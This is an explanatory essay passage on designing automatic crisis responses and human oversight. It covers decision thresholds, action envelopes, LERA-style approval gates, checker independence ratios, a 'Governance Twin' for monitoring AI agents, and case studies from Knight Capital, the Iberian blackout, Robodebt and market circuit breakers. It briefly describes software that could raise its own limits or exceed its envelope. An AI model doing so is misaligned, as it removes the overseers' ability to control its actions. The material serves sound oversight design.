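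An attacker can change *p* without anyone noticing. If 8 of the 10 alarms in a normal year are true, *p* is 80%. If an attacker sets off 90 more, only 8 in 100 are true, and *p* falls below even the 10% threshold. Software built around last year's figure would keep closing the valves. Any estimate of *p* based on accidents alone will be too high once someone starts setting off false alarms.

### What the threshold leaves out

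The calculation compares acting with waiting, but a partial response is often possible too. Suppose full closure does 9 units of harm if the alarm is false (*C* = 9), and waiting does 9 if it is true (*L* = 9). If the company closes only half the valves, it does 1 unit of harm if the alarm is false and prevents 6 of the 9 if it is true. At *p* = 30%, the expected harm is 6.3 for full closure and 2.7 for waiting. Half-closure is better than either, at 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.6.

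A single figure for *C* can also hide a rare disaster. Suppose the harm from a wrongful closure is normally 0.5, but one time in a hundred there is a fire in the district and the harm is 500. The average is about 5.5, so with *L* = 9 the threshold is 38%, whereas estimating *C* from ordinary nights alone would put the threshold at 5%.

The formula also doesn't account for who is affected by false closures. It gives the same total whether nine closures are spread across nine districts or all occur in one. If old pipes make one neighbourhood's sensors unreliable, its residents lose water more often in order to protect everyone else. The council could limit how often any household loses its water, but it would have to choose that limit on grounds of fairness.

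It makes more sense to treat rights and legal powers as conditions an action must meet before anyone does the calculation. Otherwise, a large enough *L* would justify detaining people or entering their homes on weak evidence. If someone has a right to a hearing first, a favourable result doesn't remove it.

### Setting an action envelope

Ghanem relies on an action envelope for decisions that must be made too quickly for a person to approve each one, such as cutting off a computer that is sending out stolen data. An accountable person sets the envelope, and every action in it must be reversible within a time the organisation can tolerate. People audit the actions afterwards. The machine cannot take any action outside the envelope without approval, however urgent it is.

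"A time the organisation can tolerate" has to be stated as a number, and the people affected may be able to tolerate less time than the organisation can. If a care home's water tank lasts two hours, a four-hour closure is too long for the home, even if the engineer can easily reopen the valves.

Ghanem turns the idea into a scale of autonomy and gives five criteria for placing an action on it. Three of them (time, reversibility and exposure to attackers) resemble the tests above. The other two are how severe a mistake would be and whether an independent check can verify the action.

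| Who acts | Main conditions | Ghanem's example |
|---|---|---|
| The machine, and people may learn of it afterwards | Minor consequences, fast automatic undo, an independent check and little exposure to attackers | Removing duplicate alerts |
| The machine, inside an envelope, while a person can stop it | No time for review, and the action is either easy to undo or independently verifiable | Blocking a source of traffic for a set period |
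| The machine, once a person approves | Serious or hard to undo, with time for review | Merging AI-written code that controls logins |
| A person, with advice from the machine | No good independent check, and either serious consequences or exposure to attackers | Interpreting odd behaviour in a control system |
| People only | The action would change the rules or safeguards themselves | Changing an envelope or disabling a control |

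The second row would allow an irreversible action if an independent check could verify it. Ghanem's own definition of an envelope is stricter and requires every action to be reversible. The stricter version is safer in a crisis because a check can only test what someone thought to specify. For example, even a perfect check on the water would confirm the contamination but not detect the house on fire.

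The check also has to be independent in practice. Ghanem proposes measuring how often a checker misses the acting system's own errors and dividing that by how often it misses errors from other sources. A checker that misses 30% of the acting system's errors and 10% of other errors has a ratio of 3, which makes it a much weaker safeguard than its general record suggests. Two AI models trained on similar data may miss the same errors even if different companies sell them.

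Ghanem's paper is conceptual, reports no new experiment and is about software. Ghanem warns that physical systems often can't undo their actions. The general approach still has some appeal outside research. FedScoop's *Federal AI needs an authority ladder before agents get the keys*, an opinion piece by the consultant Gleb Tsipursky, would also confine agents with limited authority to reversible actions. He suggests that every system a government buys should come with a statement of its credentials, its network reach and the actions it can take without approval. Auditors could then compare the system's behaviour with that statement.

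### Requiring judgment before every action

Liu (2026), in *LERA*, takes the opposite approach. Liu argues that most automated systems can act unless somebody interrupts them, which makes human judgment optional. Liu's proposed design, LERA, reverses this default. One part of the system judges whether to act in the present circumstances, and a separate gate blocks all action until it receives that judgment. Nothing else can open the gate, however urgent the situation or capable the software.

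Liu leaves open who or what makes the judgment, but rules out the system's internal logic. The paper also says that responsibility for irreversible consequences currently has to rest with people or with institutions they govern. The council's vote in March would probably not qualify as this judgment, because the councillors knew nothing about the circumstances of tonight's alarm.

This design would have caught the false alarm on the night of the fire if the engineer had asked the right questions. With real contamination, the delay would have let it travel 1,800 metres. Liu deliberately accepts such delays for the sake of safety and accountability where consequences are irreversible, but does not measure them.

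The threshold calculation gives a rough estimate of the losses. If 20 of 100 alarms are true and each delayed response again counts as a loss of 9 units, the company bears the losses from 80 wrongful closures under an envelope and from 20 delayed responses under LERA.

| Cost of one wrongful closure | Total cost with an envelope | Total cost with LERA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 180 |
| 9 | 720 | 180 |

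These figures make LERA look slightly better than it is, because they leave out reviewer error and the cost of the reviewer's time. Even so, LERA is far cheaper when mistakes are serious.

Neither proposal lets a machine take an urgent, irreversible action alone. Ghanem's definition excludes such actions from automation, and LERA holds them until a judgment is made. The proposals conflict over urgent actions that people can undo, and there the argument for the envelope is stronger. Blocking an action isn't always safe, since a valve that stays open lets contamination through. A sensible arrangement could use an envelope for closing the valves and a gate like LERA's for flushing the pipes.

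### Knight Capital: limits that stopped nothing

Limits on an automated system are useful only if they stop it when it reaches them. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost control of the software that sent its orders to the stock exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated, and its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes what went wrong.

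Knight Capital stopped using one function in its order software in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005 it moved the check that stopped the function once an order was filled, and did not retest the function. In July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of eight servers and missed the last one. When the market opened, orders meant for the new code set off the old function on the eighth server, which kept trading after the orders were filled. In about 45 minutes, it made 4 million trades while processing 212 customer orders, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

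Knight did have limits. One restricted the price of certain orders, but it did not apply to these 212. Another set a $2 million ceiling on the account where the unwanted trades piled up, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block an order. The unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the ceiling. Knight's main monitoring tool relied on someone watching a screen that did not show the limits. The tool raised no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy.

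Staff had chances to intervene. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent them 97 emails that mentioned the fault, but Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Once trading began, the technology team looked for the cause while the system stayed connected to the market. The team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers run the old function too. Knight had given the team no clear guidance on when to disconnect.

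A simple cap on total orders, enforced by separate software, would have stopped the trading without anyone having to understand the fault. So would a check that compared the orders leaving the system with those entering it. Knight had reviewed its controls the year before, but it mostly listed the ones it had and confirmed that they worked. When the SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty, one of its enforcement officials said in the announcement that firms must ask what would happen if each component malfunctioned. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

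### The Iberian blackout: safe actions that cascaded

Knight's trouble came from a single system, but automatic responses can also do harm when each one works more or less as its owner intended. The power grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed just after 12:30 pm on 28 April 2025. More than 50 million people lost electricity, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

The problem was excessive voltage. Power plants help to hold voltage down by absorbing *reactive power*, the part of an alternating current that does no useful work but affects the voltage. When the voltage gets dangerously high, protective equipment disconnects the plants. This protects a plant but stops it from absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rises further and more plants disconnect.

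ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), from the association of European grid operators, shows how quickly the blackout developed. A group of generators near Granada, producing 355 megawatts, disconnected at 12:32:57. Nineteen seconds later the grid lost another 727 megawatts near Badajoz, and within two more seconds it lost 928 megawatts across several provinces. By 12:33:21 the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected.

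Automatic defence plans cut off customers to rebalance the grid, and they worked as intended. But their designers had mainly prepared for a shortage of generation, not for excess voltage. Agora Energiewende, a German think tank, concluded before the final report came out that cutting off customers had pushed the voltage up further.

Some plants disconnected too early because their owners had set the protection below the required limits or without the usual time delay. But bad settings may not explain most of the losses, since T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* reports that the panel could not establish what caused most of these disconnections. The margin for error was also very small, because Spain allowed the voltage to reach 435 kilovolts and some plants had to stay connected only up to that level.

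The grid's shunt reactors could have absorbed more reactive power, but operators had to switch them on by hand. About 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use at 12:32, and operators had no time to connect the rest, so it would be wrong to conclude that the grid had too much automation. The panel recommends making this switching automatic. It found no single cause, and *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the British energy research centre UKERC, rejects the popular explanations that Spain had too much renewable energy or too little inertia, the steadying effect of heavy spinning machinery.

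Any one of these plants could have reconnected once the voltage was normal, but restoring power to the whole peninsula took up to 16 hours. A designer who checks only whether each action can be reversed on its own will therefore miss the greater danger that many machines will respond to the same conditions and make them worse for one another.

The water company could face a small version of this. Closing one district's valves can send a surge through the neighbouring pipes and stir up sediment, which the sensors there may read as contamination. If they do, the neighbouring valves close too. To guard against this, the council could limit how many districts may close at once without the engineer's approval, and the company could test all the valves together rather than one at a time.

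### Robodebt: a routine decision that was neither lawful nor minor

Organisations often begin by automating decisions that look routine. Australia did this with welfare debts in a scheme called Robodebt, which began in 2015. The government compared the fortnightly earnings people had reported to the welfare agency with the annual income in their tax records. When the figures didn't match, it often spread the annual income evenly over the year and calculated a debt from the average.

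That method fails for anyone with irregular earnings. Suppose someone spends half the year out of work on benefits, then earns A$26,000 in the other half. Spread over 26 fortnights, this looks like A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when the person truthfully reported no income. The government would demand money back, and the person would have to find old payslips to prove the debt was wrong.

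Lawyers in the social services department had warned in 2014 that the method did not fit the legislation. The government conceded a test case in 2019. The judge who approved a later settlement said the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". It also heard from the families of people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

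Robodebt was not a crisis response, and under the threshold rule it did not need to be automatic. Waiting a few weeks to check a debt costs the government almost nothing, so *L* is close to zero and the threshold is close to 100%. The government would have had to be almost certain of each debt to raise it automatically, and the averaging method was not reliable enough for that.

The scheme also looked like a good candidate for automation because its rule was easy to write down, but a complete rule can still be unlawful. The average claim was about A$4,000, which may have looked minor to an official but was a lot of money for someone on benefits. Refunds could not undo all the harm. Before an organisation automates any decision, someone independent should confirm that it has the legal power to make the decision that way, and work out the effect of the same mistake in every case at once.

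### Actions that should never run automatically

Some actions should stay with people however good the technology becomes, including changes to the arrangement itself. In Ghanem's scheme, only people may widen an envelope, disable a control or accept a remaining risk. If software could raise its own limits whenever they blocked an action, the limits would no longer constrain it, and the council's vote would no longer authorise what it did.

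The decision to use nuclear weapons is the clearest example of the other group, in which a mistake is catastrophic and impossible to undo. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged the alarm false and reported it as false. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he knew that the system was new and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had apparently triggered the alarm.

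Petrov drew on knowledge that nobody had built into the warning system. But his story is weaker evidence for human judgment than people sometimes suggest. One good decision doesn't show that people usually decide well under such pressure, and another officer might have trusted the satellites. Petrov also could not launch anything himself, and his superiors might have doubted a report of an attack too.

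There is a serious argument for automation even here. In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that new weapons could leave an American president too little time to respond to an attack. They suggested the country might need an AI-based system with responses decided in advance. They reasoned that an enemy who knew retaliation was certain would be less likely to attack.

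The case for automating a nuclear launch rests mostly on how little time there is to decide, and a launch fails the other tests for automation. Nobody can reverse it, and an enemy or a third party could try to fake the warning. No one can write a complete rule for when to kill millions of people, or expect general agreement on it. If a mistaken launch is 999 times as bad as a delayed response, a system should launch only when the probability that the attack is real exceeds 99.9%. No warning system has ever detected a real nuclear attack, so nobody could show that its alarms were that reliable. Countries can also make waiting less dangerous by putting missiles on submarines, which are likely to survive a first strike, so that a president who waits for confirmation can still retaliate.

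Governments have accepted at least part of this argument. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was a political commitment that did not define human control or provide a way to verify that either country respects it. It also covered only the decision itself, so a country could keep to it while software produced the warning, estimated the size of the attack and recommended a response, leaving a president a few minutes to agree.

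## Writing the conditions that start an automatic response

The water company's valves close when two sensors have read above the limit for one minute. The council could have required one sensor, ten seconds, or a different limit. These choices affect how often a district loses its water needlessly and how often contamination gets past the valves.

### The parts of a trigger

Whoever writes a trigger must decide what to measure, where the readings will come from, what reading starts the response, what counts as confirmation, and who may change these rules later. Since 1988, American stock exchanges have used a trigger that stops all share trading when the market falls too far in a day. After it stopped trading four times in March 2020, the exchanges and FINRA, the American brokers' self-regulatory body, examined it in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group*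 (2021).

| Part | Water company | US stock market |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Contamination in the main | Fall in the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies' shares, since the previous day's close |
| Source | The company's own sensors | The index's publisher, which sends out a new value every second |
| Threshold | The limit the council approved | 7%, 13% and 20% |
| Confirmation | Two sensors for one minute | None; a single index value is enough |
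| Who may change it | The council | The exchanges, with the SEC's approval |

A fall of 7% or 13% stops trading for 15 minutes. Each of these halts can happen only once a day, and neither can start at or after 3:25 pm. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

A trigger usually measures a proxy for the harm. Stock market circuit breakers, for example, respond to falling prices, although regulators fear a market in which sellers can find no buyers. Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, reports that the MIT finance professor Hui Chen wants regulators to look for more direct evidence that a market has stopped working. Such evidence would be harder to define in a rule. Anyone can check whether an index has fallen 7%, but traders who lost money in a halt could dispute whether the market had been "disorderly".

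The data source that triggers an automatic response can fail or be manipulated. The Working Group considered basing trading halts on the price of a single product, such as a fund that tracks the index, but rejected this because a brief imbalance of orders can push its price away from the value of the shares behind it. An index of 500 shares is harder to move, by accident or on purpose. The group also recommended that another organisation calculate the index independently as a backup.

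A trigger also works only on the systems that receive its signal. Futures on the index trade in Chicago, on an exchange that did not receive the automatic signal in March 2020. Its staff listened on a conference call and manually suspended futures trading about a minute after each halt began. About 4,400 contracts traded during those delays.

The power to change a trigger needs to be restricted. After a run of false alarms, the duty engineer might sensibly raise the contamination limit, but that would change what the council voted for. The council could let her adjust the limit within a stated range and require her to report each change.

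### Rules, standards and texts that still need a vote

In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) compares two ways of writing a law. The content of a *rule* is decided before people act, while the content of a *standard* is decided afterwards, when someone applies it to what they did. For example, "close the valves when two sensors exceed the limit for one minute" is a rule, and "close the valves when the water is unsafe" is a standard.

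According to Kaplow, rules usually take more work to create than standards but less to apply. Suppose the company would spend 1,000 hours writing a rule and one hour each time it applied it, or 100 hours writing a standard and 50 hours each time. The rule saves time overall only from the nineteenth use, so total hours alone would hardly justify writing one for an event that comes once in twenty years. The better reason to write a rule for a crisis is that the company would spend the 1,000 hours before any contamination arrived, whereas it would spend the 50 hours applying a standard while the contamination was spreading.

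But a precise rule also covers some cases it shouldn't and misses others. A cleaning crew can set off the valves, which won't respond to a poison the sensors cannot detect. Kaplow treats a law's level of detail as separate from when the law gets its content, so the council can add an exception for logged cleaning work and still have a rule. The company could instead ask an AI model to apply the standard within seconds, but the model would then have discretion that it wouldn't have under a rule.

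Governments can also prepare an agreement in advance and decide later whether to adopt it. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) recommends "off-the-shelf" agreements, which governments draft or negotiate in quiet times and adopt when a crisis makes them willing. It advises governments to fix the scope and main obligations early, make other parts easy to add or drop, and have existing bodies ready to enforce the result. Its example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, a worldwide agreement to cut hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerants that warm the climate. Chatham House says governments reached that agreement faster because a draft already existed.

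The history suggests that the draft saved little time. According to IGSD's *Nearly 200 Countries Adopt Kigali Amendment to Montreal Protocol* (2016), Micronesia and Mauritius proposed an amendment in 2009, and the United States, Canada and Mexico submitted their own in 2010. They resubmitted versions of both every year. Argentina, Brazil, India, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states opposed the idea for much of that time. All 197 parties agreed on 15 October 2016. India, Pakistan and several Gulf states got until 2028 to freeze their use of HFCs, four years longer than China. The amendment needed at least twenty ratifications, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Amendment*, and took effect in January 2019, almost ten years after the first proposal.

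Governments can draft a text before a crisis, but Chatham House accepts that whether they use it still depends on political will at the time. An automatic trigger has to be both drafted and agreed in advance. The countries that rejected cuts in 2010 would hardly have accepted a trigger that imposed them. Consent is easier to get within a single country, where Chatham House does recommend emergency powers that start automatically under defined conditions, with judicial limits and strict transparency.

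### How many activations are real

An accurate trigger can still be wrong most of the times it activates. Suppose a crisis occurs in 1% of periods, and the trigger catches 95% of crises but also activates in 2% of the periods without one. Over 10,000 periods, the results would be:

| | Crisis | No crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger activates | 95 | 198 | 293 |
| Trigger stays quiet | 5 | 9,702 | 9,707 |
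| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 293 activations are real, or about 32%. In general, if *b* is the share of periods with a crisis, *s* the share of crises the trigger catches and *f* its false-alarm rate, then

share of activations that are real = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Most alarms are false because quiet periods outnumber crises by 99 to 1. Catching every crisis would raise the share of alarms that are real only to 34%, while cutting false alarms to 0.2% of quiet periods would raise it to 83%. If crises were ten times rarer, less than 5% of the original trigger's alarms would be real.

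Under the threshold rule for acting on uncertain alarms, a 32% chance that an alarm is real is enough to close the valves if a wrongful closure does little harm, but not if it does as much harm as a delayed closure. People may also stop trusting a system that is usually wrong, even if the harm from its errors is acceptable.

A false-alarm rate can't be interpreted unless the period it covers is known. A district would have about seven false closures a year if the rate were 2% a day, but nearly 29 a day if it were 2% a minute. A buyer who is told that a system is "98% accurate" should therefore ask how often it checks.

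Requiring a second sensor to agree can greatly reduce false activations. If two sensors each have the rates above and err independently, both will detect about 90% of crises, and both will give a false alarm in only 0.04% of quiet periods. About 96% of activations would then be real, but the company would miss about ten crises in a hundred instead of five.

That gain disappears quickly if the sensors share a weakness. Suppose half of each sensor's false alarms come from cleaning crews who set off both sensors at once. The joint false-alarm rate is then about 1%, and fewer than half of the activations are real. Two sensors of different types, placed some distance apart, are therefore a better check than two identical ones side by side.

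All these calculations depend on rates that nobody knows precisely, because crises are rare. The United States had eight recessions between 1970 and 2020, and a trigger that catches only 69% of crises in the long run will still catch eight in a row about one time in twenty.

### The Sahm rule and its signal in 2024

In *Direct Stimulus Payments to Individuals* (2019), the economist Claudia Sahm proposed that the American government automatically send people money when a recession begins. Payments would start when the average unemployment rate over the latest three months is at least half a percentage point above the lowest three-month average of the previous year. Averaging over three months works as a confirmation rule, since one odd month rarely moves the average that far.

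The rule had closely tracked the recessions since 1970. In July 2024, the three-month average reached 4.13%, which was 0.53 points above its low of 3.6% and enough to cross the threshold. But the economy grew by 2.8% that year. Sahm had doubted that a recession was under way. She pointed out that immigration had increased the number of people looking for work, which can raise the unemployment rate without anyone losing a job.

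Rising unemployment had become a less reliable sign of recession because the labour market had changed, not because of a problem with the figures. More checks on the data would not have revealed this, but an economist could have discovered it by asking why unemployment was rising.

The false alarm had no direct cost because Congress had never adopted the payments Sahm proposed. They would have come to about $200 billion in the first year, or 0.7% of national income. The government could not easily have taken that money back, and the payments might have pushed up prices because the economy was still growing.

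### Thresholds that no longer fit

A threshold can become too strict or too loose without any change in how the economy works. In 1988 the American exchanges agreed to stop trading if the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies fell by 250 points, which was then 12% of its value. As share prices rose, 250 points became a smaller percentage of the index. The exchanges raised the threshold to 350 points in January 1997, which was about 5.4% of the index at the time but only 4.5% by October.

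On 27 October 1997 the trigger stopped trading for the first time. Prices kept falling when trading resumed, and a second threshold, set at a fall of 550 points (about 7%), closed the market for the rest of the day. The SEC's staff concluded that the thresholds were much too low. The market had fallen by 4.5% on 11 earlier days since 1945, and the staff found little evidence that it had been running out of buyers. The two thresholds were also so close together that the first halt may have encouraged people to sell before the second.

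The exchanges switched to percentages in 1998 and set the thresholds at 10%, 20% and 30%. These were too high to halt trading in the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow fell about 9% and recovered within minutes. Some shares briefly traded for one cent. Even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading, because the crash began at 2:32 pm and the rules allowed no halt for a 10% fall after 2:30. The people who set that time limit probably did not expect a crash to be over before the market closed.

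The present thresholds date from 2012, as do the use of the broader S&P 500 index and the daily recalculation from the previous day's close. The MWCB Working Group counted 16 days since 1962 on which that index had fallen by 7%, or about one every four years, though four of them came within ten days in March 2020.

### Four halts in March 2020

| Date | Time of halt | Lowest point of the day | Change at close |
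|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 am | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 am | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 am | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56 pm | −9.8% | −5.2% |

On 16 March the trigger activated one second after the market opened at 9:30, before most of the index's 500 shares had completed their opening auctions. A confirmation rule could have required the index to stay below the threshold for a few minutes, or most shares to have started trading. The Working Group considered preventing such early halts but decided against it, partly because the auctions after each halt had gone well.

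It concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. Prices swung less after trading resumed, and every share in the index was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. But prices might have settled without a halt, and the exchanges were judging their own rules.

*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* offers a stronger test, comparing changes in one group with those in a comparison group. It finds that the halts made prices more volatile just after trading resumed and widened the gap between buying and selling prices. The halts also increased trading, particularly purchases of the shares that had fallen most, and the study concludes that they helped on balance. Chen is more doubtful, as he saw no obvious signs that the market had stopped working before the halts and thinks it would probably have kept working without them.

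The index fell by 7% each time trading halted in March 2020, but nobody can say with confidence whether the four halts were successes or false alarms. The same difficulty affects any trigger meant to prevent something. If the valves close and nobody falls ill, the closure may have saved people or been unnecessary.

### When people know the trigger

People who know a halt is coming may act before it starts. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models this "magnet effect" mathematically. Investors dislike holding shares they cannot sell, because bad news may arrive during the halt. As the market nears the threshold, some sell to avoid being trapped, and the price has to drop further to attract buyers. This drop brings the halt closer, which gives others a reason to sell too.

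The researchers looked at trading in S&P 500 futures between 2013 and 2020. As the market approached a threshold, prices became more volatile, further falls became more likely and trading increased, as the model predicted. But large falls tend to make markets volatile anyway, so the pattern alone does not prove that the prospect of a halt caused it.

The Working Group found no magnet effect at 7% or 13%. It noted that the index fell 6.07% on 11 March 2020 before turning back, and that after the halt on 16 March it fell to 12.18% without reaching 13%. This is weak evidence, because it concerns where prices stopped, while the model mainly describes how they move as they approach a threshold. The World Federation of Exchanges (WFE) found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts. That is more direct evidence against a rush to sell, though the WFE also represents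 exchanges.

China's experience was much worse. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes if its main share index moved by 5%, and for the rest of the day if it moved by 7%. The market reached both thresholds on 4 January and again on 7 January, when it closed within half an hour of opening. The authorities suspended the rule the next day.

Researchers disagree about how much of the trouble the halts caused. *Unintended consequences of market wide circuit breakers in China*, by Kim, Suardi and Zhao, found that the halts failed to stabilise prices, delayed the market's response to news and contributed to volatility. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) found that, on one measure, the pull of a price limit grew six-fold as the index came within 3% of a halt. But this result comes from a small group of shares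 rising towards their daily ceiling, so it is better evidence of a rush to trade than of a rush to sell. *Do Circuit Breakers Impede Trading Behavior?* found no magnet effect between the two thresholds.

China's thresholds were risky however that dispute is resolved. Chen argues that a threshold should reflect how much a market normally moves. Chinese shares normally move more than American ones, yet China set its first threshold lower. Its thresholds for a short pause and a full closure were also only two percentage points apart, compared with 13 in the United States. If investors sell because they fear being trapped, they have less reason to sell ahead of a 15-minute halt than ahead of a closure for the day.

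It is usually better to publish the threshold for an automatic response and make the consequences of crossing it gradual. A secret threshold would be harder to anticipate, but people cannot meaningfully consent to a condition they are not allowed to read. If a water company announced that it would cut off a whole district at a certain reading, residents might fill their baths as the readings rose, and the pressure would drop just when firefighters needed it. Reducing the flow in stages would give residents less reason to rush to store water.

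### Triggers that wait for the harm

A trigger can measure the right thing but activate too late. In 2017 the World Bank launched an insurance scheme to send money to poor countries early in an epidemic. Investors bought bonds that paid high interest, but they lost some or all of their money if an outbreak met certain conditions. These included lasting twelve weeks and killing at least 20 people in a second country.

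The World Health Organization declared COVID-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020. The firm that checked the insurance conditions confirmed 78 days later, on 17 April, that the outbreak had met them. The scheme then allocated about $196 million to 64 countries, an average of roughly $3 million each. It had paid nothing for an Ebola epidemic that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 and killed more than 2,000 people, because too few of them died in a second country.

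The twelve-week wait was a confirmation rule that protected investors from paying for outbreaks that would soon have ended, and it probably made the insurance cheaper. But it was far too long for a scheme that was supposed to pay early, because an outbreak that doubles every week grows 4,096-fold in twelve weeks.

In Bangladesh that same year, the United Nations instead agreed a plan and set aside the money before the flood season, with a trigger based on forecasts of the Jamuna river. A flood forecast about ten days ahead was the signal for agencies to prepare, and a more certain one about five days ahead released the money. In July, as the river rose, the World Food Programme sent about $53 by mobile phone to each of some 23,000 households.

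*Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2021) compared families who received the money with similar families who did not. Recipients were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood. Three months later they were eating better, had lost fewer possessions and had taken on less expensive debt. The agencies had not assigned the money at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The study mainly compares cash with no cash, so it gives weaker evidence of how much of the benefit came from paying early.

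Floods in Bangladesh were an easier problem than the pandemic. Scientists can forecast a river several days ahead, but nobody could have forecast COVID-19 that way. False alarms also did much less harm in Bangladesh, since $53 still helps a poor family if the flood never comes, so it was reasonable to act on a forecast. The pandemic scheme had to satisfy investors who would lose money on every false alarm, so it paid out only after people had died.

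Even a slow legislature can sometimes act before an automatic trigger would. In 2020 the American government enacted emergency payments on 27 March, six weeks before Sahm's trigger would have activated on 8 May, when the April unemployment figures came out. Congress could see businesses closing and did not need to wait for a three-month average.

### The case nobody foresaw

Even a timely and accurate trigger depends on someone having anticipated the kind of crisis. Rohde (2026), in *Delegation Without Living Governance*, argues that once systems act faster than people can oversee them, "rules written in advance cannot govern outcomes". The argument is about AI agents. People writing a rule today cannot anticipate what an agent will decide in two years, and a later investigation cannot undo the result. The valves that cut off the fire crew illustrate another of Rohde's warnings, that a system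 may follow its instructions too well and sacrifice everything its designers forgot to mention.

The Space Review's *Decisions without deciders* describes military satellite networks in which software decides whose communications to slow down when capacity runs short. Engineers choose the settings months earlier, often without seeing them as decisions about who matters most. At the speed this software works, the article argues, governance is "whatever was specified before the crisis".

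Rohde's remedy is a "Governance Twin", a separate system that would monitor an AI agent as it works, detect when its behaviour starts to drift and give people a way to intervene. The paper is conceptual and does not test such a system. Part of the original difficulty remains, because someone would have to specify in advance the expected norms and boundaries against which the twin compares the agent's behaviour. The twin might still catch gradual changes that a fixed threshold would miss.

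The seriousness of the objection depends on what the trigger starts. If it starts an agent that chooses its own measures, the people who approved the trigger have decided only when the agent begins. If it starts a 15-minute halt, they know everything the response can do, though not every circumstance in which it will occur. Rohde accepts that advance rules are necessary and denies only that they are sufficient. Limiting what the automatic response can do therefore answers much of the objection, but it leaves more situations for people to handle.

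Scheduled revision addresses another part of the problem. The exchanges made their largest changes after the trigger failed in 1997 and 2010. Simple arithmetic in yearly reviews after 1988 would have shown that the 250-point threshold was shrinking relative to the index. Rehearsals can find faults in rules that nobody has yet needed. While preparing for a 2019 test of what would follow a 20% fall, the exchanges discovered that they planned to reopen in different ways the next morning, and that one of the central data systems would have rejected the official closing prices. They had fixed both problems by the end of March 2020, and no 20% halt has happened since.

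Neither of these helps when an unforeseen crisis arrives before the next review, so the arrangement also needs a way to hand the decision to people. The software should call the engineer when readings go missing, sensors disagree, or conditions move outside the range in which the rule was tested. The Space Review recommends naming in advance the person who can order or override a decision and must answer for it. It also recommends that systems record what they observed, how confident they were, which options they considered and which software version was running. A reviewer could use those records to tell whether the rule or the information was at fault.

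People should also be able to act when the trigger conditions have not been met. When the pandemic insurance paid nothing for Ebola in Congo, a separate fund at the same facility could still give money because its managers had discretion to approve grants. The water company's engineer likewise needs the power to close a valve when residents report a strange smell but the sensors detect nothing.

Some crises that the rule does not cover will still move too fast for the engineer. If a poison that the sensors cannot detect reaches the hospital in twenty minutes, the valves will not close automatically and nobody will have time to decide whether to close them. The company would need to protect the hospital another way, such as with a separate water tank that lasts until the engineer knows what is wrong.

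## Placing the points at which people approve, stop or reverse

A trigger determines when the software starts, but the council must also decide when a person can step in. The company could ask the engineer to approve the closure before the valves start to close, let her stop it partway, or leave her to reverse it afterwards. Each option lets her catch different mistakes.

### Five kinds of intervention point

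| Intervention point | What a person does | Delay added to the response | Errors it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before | Permits this particular action | All the time needed to reach someone and decide | Any error the approver can see in advance |
| Veto window | Stops an announced action before it takes effect | The length of the window, even if nobody objects | Errors that someone notices before the window ends |
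| Pause | Halts the system where it is | None at the start | Faults that are still spreading |
| Override during | Replaces the system's choice with another | None at the start | A wrong choice whose effects build up slowly |
| Reversal after | Undoes a completed action | None | Errors found late, if someone can still undo the effects |

A pause requires less knowledge than an override. Knight Capital's staff could have disconnected their system without knowing what was wrong with it, but they had to find the fault before they could correct it. A pause can also do harm. A valve that stops halfway still lets contaminated water through, so the designer has to specify a safe position for it.

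One arrangement can use several of these points. In *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem*, Huynh, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe a small laboratory system they built to defend school and university networks. Fixed rules sort each alert by risk. The system may block a high-risk address at once, without prior approval, because delay does the most harm there. It waits for an administrator's approval if the risk is medium, and only watches a low-risk address.

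To limit the damage from mistakes, the blocks expire and administrators can undo them. The system also checks a list of protected addresses twice, the second time just before it acts, so an administrator can still prevent a block by adding the address between the two checks. Huynh and colleagues used simulated alerts, so their tests do not show how often the system would block a genuine user.

### How long a veto window must be

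A veto window must be longer than the total time people need to notice the announcement, assemble, decide and send the veto.

While the window is open, the harm that the action should prevent may continue. Let *H* be the time from the announcement until that harm becomes irreversible, and *E* the time the action takes to work. The window has to end early enough for the action to succeed, so *W* + *E* must be less than *H*. Together, the two conditions are

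*N* + *A* < *W* < *H* − *E*

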